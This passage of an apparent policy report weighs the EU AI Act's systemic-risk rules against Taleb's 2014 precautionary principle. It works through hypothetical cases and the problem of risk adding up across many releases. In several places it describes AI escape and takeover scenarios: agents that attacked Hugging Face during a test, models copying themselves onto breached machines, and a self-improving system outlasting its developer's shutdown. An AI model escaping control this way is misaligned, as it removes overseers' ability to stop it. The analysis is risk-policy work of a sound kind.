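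They consider three readings of "specific" in the Act's definition. If the whole category of risk must be new, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also assist with hacking or disinformation. If the capability only has to be present in the most advanced models, almost any risk of language models qualifies, since these models all produce text. They would like a reading that broad, but think the law's wording supports a middle one, in which advanced models must make the risk significantly greater.

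Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which the hallucination rate fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with GPT-4. A risk that shrinks as models improve is hard to call specific to the best ones, however much total harm it does. Hacker and colleagues allow that hallucinations might still qualify if better models state their errors more convincingly.

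The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the frontier, and the Commission confirms that the level is not fixed. A model could therefore leave the class because its competitors had improved. A model that could help someone create a dangerous virus does not become safer when a better model appears, though a changing threshold may make sense for faults that matter less as people switch to newer products.

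The contrast with finance is slightly overstated, because financial regulators also single out individual institutions. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, identifies globally important banks by their size, connections, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace, and those banks must hold extra capital. But most of these indicators describe a bank's place in the financial system, while training compute describes how a developer made a model. The user numbers in Annex XIII are the nearest equivalent, and the criticism would be much weaker if the Commission relied on them more.

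Hacker and colleagues' own concept of systemic risk is very broad and includes large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and AI's environmental damage. These can be serious without threatening anything like ruin, so their criteria would be a poor basis for deciding when to forbid a technology. They propose the criteria for a different purpose, which is to have companies and regulators assess more kinds of harm, and a broad concept has fewer drawbacks there.

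### The defence of a compute threshold

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It defends the measure on practical grounds: compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate before training starts. Evidence of harm may arrive only after millions of people are using the model. Companies can contest the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. On this reading, the threshold selects models for closer scrutiny rather than defining harm.

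Hacker and colleagues accept most of this defence. They agree that lawmakers may limit the heaviest duties by compute, test results or company size, to spare small firms or to focus on the most likely sources of danger. But they object that the Act merges this choice with the definition of systemic risk. The defence therefore justifies the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51 but not the wording of Article 3, which makes high-impact capabilities part of that definition.

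The compute threshold also misses more of the models it is meant to catch as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes only 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. The Commission can lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models too.

Some dangerous models also fall outside the filter. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model that could be used for good or harm, including by making bioweapons easier to develop. The paper concludes that ESM3 seems to fall into a blind spot, partly because the Commission's guidelines mainly cover models that generate language, images or video, and exclude models that only simulate physical systems as too specialised. The 2014 test has no such limit, so it would still apply to a specialised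 model that could plausibly help start a ruinous pandemic.

### A small model in many hospitals or banks

Suppose that 2,000 hospitals use the same model to help set drug doses. The model has 8 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, that is enough compute to suggest a general-purpose model, but it is only about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk presumption. The model also has fewer than the 10,000 business users specified in Annex XIII.

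The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk after weighing all the criteria. Its website describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact". The company could reply that an error in drug doses is not specific to advanced capabilities, and nobody knows how a court would decide. The hospitals' software may separately count as a high-risk AI system, which brings other duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Omnibus delayed those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Banks have additional protection because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers whose failure would disrupt the sector.

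A faulty update could cause every hospital's copy of the model to make errors on the same day. Many patients might die, but the 2014 test would probably still leave the decision to cost-benefit analysis, because doctors could stop using the model and the health system would survive. The small model therefore avoids the strictest treatment under both tests, but for unrelated reasons. Its capabilities are too modest for the Act's presumption of systemic risk, and the loss is too limited to count as ruin under the 2014 test.

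Hacker and colleagues' approach is more useful here because it focuses on how many hospitals would fail together and how long they could work without the model. A regulator would need this information to prevent the harm.

### A very large model in an isolated laboratory

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and keeps it on computers with no outside connection. Whether the Act applies depends mainly on what the company plans to do with the model. Article 3 excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the company intends to sell the model, the Commission expects the company to notify it and manage risks from the start of training.

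It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out an argument that a developer legally places a model on the market as soon as it builds the model into a system for its own use. Without this reading, the law might cover weaker AI inside a company but not the strongest. Either way, the law would not cover a model that researchers only study.

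Under the 2014 test, the company's commercial plans make no difference. If the isolation is dependable, any accident stays in the laboratory, and ordinary risk management is enough. If the model could cause ruin after escaping, the company would need near-certainty that it cannot escape. A developer's assurance would not meet that standard, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

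Suppose such a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year, and an escape has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to ruin. The annual risk of ruin is then 1 in 100,000, which a regulator might well accept for one laboratory. If 50 laboratories run the same risk for 20 years, the total chance of ruin is about 1%. Taleb and his co-authors would judge the practice by that total. The Act assigns duties model by model and sets no limit on the combined risk, so that risk could keep growing even if every laboratory met its obligations.

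## Which kinds of AI fall on which side

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to "an action or policy", so the verdict on an AI model depends on what somebody does with it and which systems it can reach. A drug-dosing model used in 2,000 hospitals could do harm in quite different ways from a much larger model in a sealed laboratory. The possible harm from the same set of weights also depends on whether a company studies them on an isolated machine, offers the model through a website, publishes the weights, or runs thousands of internet-connected agents on them.

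AI as a whole therefore doesn't fall on one side of the test. The complaint that "GMO" refers to a method rather than a shared hazard applies even more to "AI", which covers both spam filters and agents that break into computers.

The table applies the five working questions to six cases, the last of which is hypothetical:

| Case | Does it spread? | Does its harm spread? | Do failures coincide? | Can people undo it? | Could it cause ruin? | Verdict |
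|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifier on an offline computer | No | No | Only if many sites use it | Yes | No | Local |
| Hosted chatbot | No | A little, through its output | Yes | Yes, its developer can | Not on present evidence | Systemic reach, mostly small losses |
| One hosted model across critical services | No | Yes, between services | Yes | Only if the services can run without it | Unlikely | Systemic, short of ruin |
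| Open-weight frontier model | Yes, when people copy it | Depends on its abilities | Partly | No | Only with certain abilities | Precaution if it has those abilities |
| Large fleet of internet-connected agents | Behaviour does, copies only in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, while one operator runs them all | Not shown | Systemic, with precaution if copies could outlast a shutdown |
| System that does AI research and obtains its own hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Precaution |

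"Systemic" in the last column describes how far the harm could reach. "Precaution" means that the 2014 rule applies in full.

### Where each verdict is weakest

A program that reads X-rays on one hospital's unconnected computer can injure only that hospital's patients, and the hospital can switch it off. The harm is local, like that of a reactor accident, but far smaller. It stays local only while few places use the program. If 5,000 hospitals buy it, it will make the same mistakes at all of them, even though their computers aren't connected. Being offline would then slow the repair, because a technician would have to visit each machine, as many did after the CrowdStrike failure.

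A hosted chatbot fits the second of the 2014 paper's four quadrants, systemic exposure with thin tails, although the thin tails are doubtful. A bad update can reach millions of users in a day, but most of them lose little, and the developer can restore the old version. However, millions of harmless conversations are almost no evidence of how likely it is that one user will learn how to make a virus more contagious. The developer can watch for and block such requests, but its safeguards would have to work the first time.

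When one hosted model helps run hospitals, payments and power stations, a fault can strike all of them on the same day, and each failure can make the others worse, so the losses probably have a fat tail. The precautionary principle would apply under the paper's quadrant table, but the paper's text reserves it for irreversible ruin, and the 2008 crash, the paper's own example of a global shock, fell well short of that. This report's table follows the text and does not apply the principle. That verdict assumes that the services still have the staff and skills to work without the model, which may become less true every year.

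The paper's advice for this case also draws on what it calls the 1/n rule, under which an investor divides money equally among n funds so that no single error is ruinous. The rule works best when the funds' losses are unrelated. When they are correlated, Taleb and his co-authors say, the investor must also reduce the total exposure. Rival AI models share many of their errors, so protecting critical services would require keeping some of the work free of AI as well as buying from several suppliers.

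The release of an open-weight frontier model clearly cannot be reversed, but whether it could lead to ruin is uncertain. That depends on whether the model could give someone the missing help for a mass-casualty attack, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. Developers can test for dangerous abilities before release, but other people may later make the model more capable with fine-tuning or better tools. A reassuring test result therefore shows only the minimum the model will be able to do, and if a later test gives a worse result, the model cannot be withdrawn.

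The verdict on a fleet of agents holds only if one operator can stop them all. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 because they ran on machines it controlled or could cut off. If agents installed working copies on other people's machines, the outcome would depend on the copies' reproduction number, which is the average number of new copies each one makes.

The hypothetical system would be less dangerous if it lacked either of its two abilities. If it could do AI research but not obtain hardware, people could turn off its computers. If it could seize hardware but not improve itself, it would be like a computer worm, which defenders can study and eventually catch up with. A system with both abilities might improve faster than its defenders and keep running after its developer had shut down the original.

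A highly intelligent AI might still do no harm. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, doubts that great intelligence combines easily with any goal whatever. He argues that education has generally improved people's aims as well as their abilities, so a machine that had mastered moral philosophy might come to question a destructive goal, though he accepts that it might not. His argument is a reason to think disaster less likely, but it draws on human history, and a single exception could be enough to cause ruin. Under the 2014 rule, a suspected risk is enough to require precaution, so such doubts do not change the verdict.

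### One release or a thousand

Each verdict also depends on how many actions people judge together. Precautionary principles call for caution once a possible harm passes some threshold of likelihood and severity. They appeal partly because they seem to stop governments from delaying action on risks that are hard to measure. Thoma (2020), in *Time for Caution*, questions whether they can do this, because risks large enough to pass the threshold usually build up over time through steps that each add little.

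If developers release a thousand AI models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one causes ruin is about 9.5%. Under a 1% threshold for caution, each release passes on its own, although the combined risk is more than nine times the limit.

Vredenburgh applies Thoma's problem to AI and argues that it is hard to escape. The threshold is probably vague, so even a developer who knows that the total is close to it can say that one more model makes no difference. A government also cannot do what is right at both scales, because they lead to opposite decisions. For a single model, the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny, so the principle may even favour release. Vredenburgh expects politicians' choice of scale to depend on culture and their time horizons, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic about that choice.

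She also considers waiting for an accident that frightens people into a ban. The accident would have to be bad enough to change policy but not to end civilisation. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a means to help others, which many moral theories forbid. Without that intention, she thinks, humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

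The figure of 9.5% is uncertain because it assumes that the releases are independent. They might instead all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method ever produces a model that turns against its users. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it does, and every release would then be ruinous, the total risk is still only 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If no two releases could both be ruinous, the total would be 10%. Without knowing how the risks are related, one can say only that the total lies between 0.01% and 10%. It is probably near the lower end for thousands of variants of one base model, and higher for a series of models with new abilities.

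One answer to the scope problem is to set a limit on the total and divide it up. To keep the combined risk of a thousand independent releases below 1%, each could carry at most

1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.001%

or about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the original figure. This avoids the argument that one more release makes no difference, since each one uses up part of a fixed allowance. But somebody would have to decide how many releases the allowance must cover, and then count them across competing companies and countries. It would also require an ability to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, which nobody has for AI.

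Like Thoma's problem, the 2014 paper's reservation about nuclear power in large quantities concerns the combined effect of many units. In the example of a thousand releases, each release carries a small chance of ruin, and the chances add up. But a single reactor carries practically no chance of ruin, and the worry is that a large number of reactors might create a kind of harm that no single one could.

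AI can become dangerous in both ways. In the case of the thousand releases, small chances of ruin add up. The model in critical services is closer to the reactors, since the risk is local when one hospital relies on it and becomes systemic only when most hospitals, banks and power stations do. A limit on the risk of each release would miss this danger. Regulators would need to limit dependence, for example by capping the share of a country's hospitals that may rely on the same model, and they could measure that share far more easily than a tiny probability.

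### Connections and imagined catastrophes

Connections between systems are not enough to justify precaution. The internet and container shipping link almost the whole world, and both have done serious harm by spreading computer worms and invasive species, respectively. A rule against everything that connects distant places would forbid both, but neither has a known route to irreversible ruin. Taleb and his co-authors would generally prefer barriers over bans. Port inspections and network filters are such barriers. The equivalent for a fleet of agents is to divide it into groups that cannot reach one another.

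Grist takes the objection further, arguing that anything that can reproduce, spread and evolve has some potential for ruin. A consistent rule would therefore ban cloning, tissue culture and every other form of plant breeding along with genetic engineering. Eventually it would ban farming, and people would starve. The 2014 paper argues that natural change is safer because it starts small and fails locally. Grist's counterexample is the microbes that began to produce oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life then, and the resulting change in climate led to a mass extinction.

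The oxygen counterexample matters for open-weight models because thousands of people adjust them in small steps and keep what works. The 2014 paper classes this kind of tinkering as safe, but the oxygen case suggests that small steps protect the wider system only if harmful variants tend to die out. A variant that thrives while damaging everything around it can spread as far as its surroundings allow.

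Grist concludes that when every option carries some chance of ruin, people have to ask which is riskier, and that answering this takes subject specialists as well as experts in probability. The six verdicts support this. Knowing who holds a system's weights and what it can connect to narrows the answer far more than knowing only that it is AI.

Grist accepts an AI takeover as a case for precaution because people can imagine how it might happen, but catastrophes are easy to imagine. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader discussing the 2014 paper recalled a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the earth. Another reader observed that you can find cranks who believe that anything might cause anything.

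A stricter version of the principle would exclude most such stories. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a formulation that calls for restrictions only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. The collider fails this condition because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth.

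The hypothetical AI system partly meets it. In test networks, models have already broken into computers and installed working copies of themselves on them. Other steps have much less support, especially the claims that a system could keep its hardware supplied and repaired without human help and that it would try to. Nothing like such a system has existed before, so there is also no natural record to provide reassurance. The mechanism is therefore incomplete but not fanciful, and the case for precaution grows stronger as experiments fill in the missing steps.

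The 2014 paper is mainly about dangers that nobody has thought of, and a rule that requires a plausible mechanism will miss them. People also disagree about what is plausible, depending on what they already believed. Even so, the requirement seems worth keeping for AI, because without it the principle could be used against a spam filter as easily as against a self-improving system.

### When the loss is infinite

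The 2014 paper treats ruin as an infinite loss, so any risk of ruin, however small, has the same infinite expected loss. Comparing expected losses therefore can't help someone choose between a 50% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk. Taleb and his co-authors apply the principle to possible global harm whatever the probabilities, "whether they are large or small", so they don't avoid this problem by limiting the principle to likely dangers.

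They do treat some risks as zero for practical purposes, but mainly because of nature's long record, which no AI system has. Another option is to compare the probabilities of ruin first and use benefits only to break ties. That would at least rank the 50% risk below the other, but it would also mean giving up every hospital in the world to reduce the risk of ruin by one part in a trillion, which hardly anyone would accept.

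It is more reasonable to treat ruin as a very large but finite loss. One commenter on Gelman's blog argues that ruin ends the growth of human welfare but does not make the total infinitely negative, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. If p is the probability of ruin and L the loss it would cause, an action with benefit B is then acceptable if

p < B / L

Suppose an AI system would save a million lives and ruin would kill all 8 billion people alive. The system is acceptable if its risk of ruin is below 1 in 8,000. If ruin would also prevent the lives of 800 billion future people, the limit falls to about 1 in 800,000. This rule keeps most of the paper's strictness, because it still requires near-certainty when the potential loss is this large. But it rejects bad risks while permitting negligible ones, and it allows a slightly larger risk for a larger benefit.

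In the finite version, the result also depends on how people value future generations, and in this example that choice changes the limit a hundredfold. Supporters of the 2014 rule may prefer infinity because it leaves less room for such arguments. A developer allowed to estimate p and B for its own product has every reason to estimate p low and B high.

### The risk of going without AI

The argument from infinite loss also assumes that only action can lead to ruin. Gelman is wary of appeals to the burden of proof for a related reason. They can resemble a one-sided bet, in which someone counts the possible losses but not the gains. He still agrees with the 2014 paper that society should treat correlated dangers, such as global wars, differently from individual ones, such as car crashes. A commenter on his blog suggests that a technology's benefits might be infinite too. The calculation would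 then subtract one infinity from another and give no answer.

Aaronson puts the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at a similar or higher figure. Even before AI, he considered an existential catastrophe within a century much more likely than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change or ecosystem collapse. He therefore favours continuing AI research, "with extreme caution".

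Comparing one risk of ruin with another does not require a value for L. Let r be the risk of ruin from everything except AI, s the share of that risk that AI would remove, and a the new risk that AI would add. If the risks are independent, AI makes survival more likely when

a < s × r / (1 − r + s × r)

If r is, for illustration, 10% and AI would remove half of the other risks, it improves the odds of survival as long as its own risk is below about 5.3%. If it would remove only a tenth, its own risk has to be below 1.1%. Aaronson's 2% lies between these limits, so whether AI improves the odds depends on s, for which there is hardly any evidence. AI might also raise the other risks, for example by destabilising nuclear deterrence, which would make s negative.

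Building AI later is also an option, so the possibility of competing ruin is a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against delay. A 10% risk per century is about 1% per decade, so if AI would halve it, waiting ten years would add about half a percentage point of risk. The delay would be worth it if safety research in those ten years could cut AI's own risk from 2% to 1%, but not if the research achieved little or less careful developers used the time to catch up.

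In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson uses nuclear power as a warning against excessive caution. He argues that activists in the 1970s and 1980s, who believed they were protecting the world, made reactors slow and expensive to build, which increased dependence on fossil fuels and contributed to climate change. He allows that later developments might change this judgment again. The example does not count against the 2014 test, which leaves small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. The 2014 paper warns that people often mistake local harm for ruin, and compares the overreaction to dangerous surgery for a benign growth.

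Defenders of precaution sometimes answer with the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to bet. For a bet that pays even money and wins with probability w, the share to stake is

2w − 1

A gambler who wins 75% of the time should bet half of what he has. If he bets everything each time, his average winnings are higher, but he has a 76% chance of losing everything within five rounds. On this view, society should bet freely on most technologies, which usually pay off, but never stake its whole future on one.

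The comparison with gambling is useful but inconclusive. The Kelly criterion rests on the same assumption about ruin as the 2014 paper, because it maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It also leads to smaller bets rather than none, which for AI would mean limited deployments, expanded only if the earlier ones go well. Refusing AI is also not as safe as leaving a casino, because people would still face war and disease.

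Taleb and his co-authors give their own answer under the heading "the technological salvation fallacy". They start from iatrogenics, harm doctors do while trying to help, and list 18 medical examples. Each intervention passed the best tests available, but the tests could not reproduce all the conditions of real use. They conclude that the further a remedy departs from solutions that have survived natural selection, the more hidden harm it may do. They therefore prefer to deal with a danger by simpler means.

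The paper's answer works well where a simpler remedy exists. Governments can reduce the danger of nuclear war by cutting their arsenals, without a superintelligent adviser. The answer works less well where no such remedy exists or where people have failed for decades to use it. The medical list is also mixed. Doctors have given up lobotomy, but they still prescribe antibiotics because the benefits are worth the side effects. The paper is concerned with systemic harm, not mild side effects, so its answer is strongest against the hypothetical self-improving system and very weak against a program that reads X-rays.

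### Precaution as a legal duty

Some lawyers accept that advanced AI may be a systemic danger and argue that governments already have a duty to act on it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it is code that anyone with enough computing power can run. A superintelligent system might also copy itself across the internet, leaving no central way to shut it down. Druzin had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

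Druzin and his co-authors argue in two main steps. They first claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law, which began in environmental law but now also appears in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. It therefore covers threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they put human extinction from AI in this category. They recall that small island states used the same reasoning about climate change in 1991. The states' representative said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" at a time when the science was less settled than it is now.

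Druzin and his co-authors next turn to the right to life, which nearly all states recognise. They argue that it obliges states to protect people from serious threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Human rights law also has courts and monitoring bodies that hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find an international court that can rule on precaution alone.

International courts have given this argument mixed support. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But in 2006, a World Trade Organization panel hearing a dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified products noted that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle of law. And in 2010, in a case about pulp mills on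 the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice ruled that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the relevant treaty.

The burden of proof is central to the 2014 rule. Druzin and his co-authors concede that reversing it in general does not have enough international support, but they think a reversal would make sense for AI, since developers know most about their own products. A judge made a similar point in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. The point about developers' knowledge is sound, although a developer that does not understand its own model cannot prove much about it either way.

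Critics of AI regulation reply that the benefits are certain while the existential risk is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. They often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of precaution. Druzin and his co-authors point out that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for these, with a large margin of safety, though he wants governments to choose the cheapest measures that work.

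This legal duty would be much milder than the 2014 rule. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", so a government could probably meet its obligations by requiring tests, sharing information with other countries and restricting the most dangerous systems. It would not have to keep them banned until their safety was nearly certain.

The argument is more convincing when it says that countries may restrict dangerous AI than when it says they must. Courts have repeatedly let governments restrict products while the science was uncertain, and a country that limited dangerous AI could cite those rulings in defending against trade complaints. There is less support for the claim that a country breaks the law by doing nothing. In either form, the argument covers only some kinds of AI. It applies to a system that might escape its developer's control, and perhaps to the publication of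 weights that could help someone start a pandemic, but a hosted chatbot or an offline classifier would not normally pose the threat the argument depends on.
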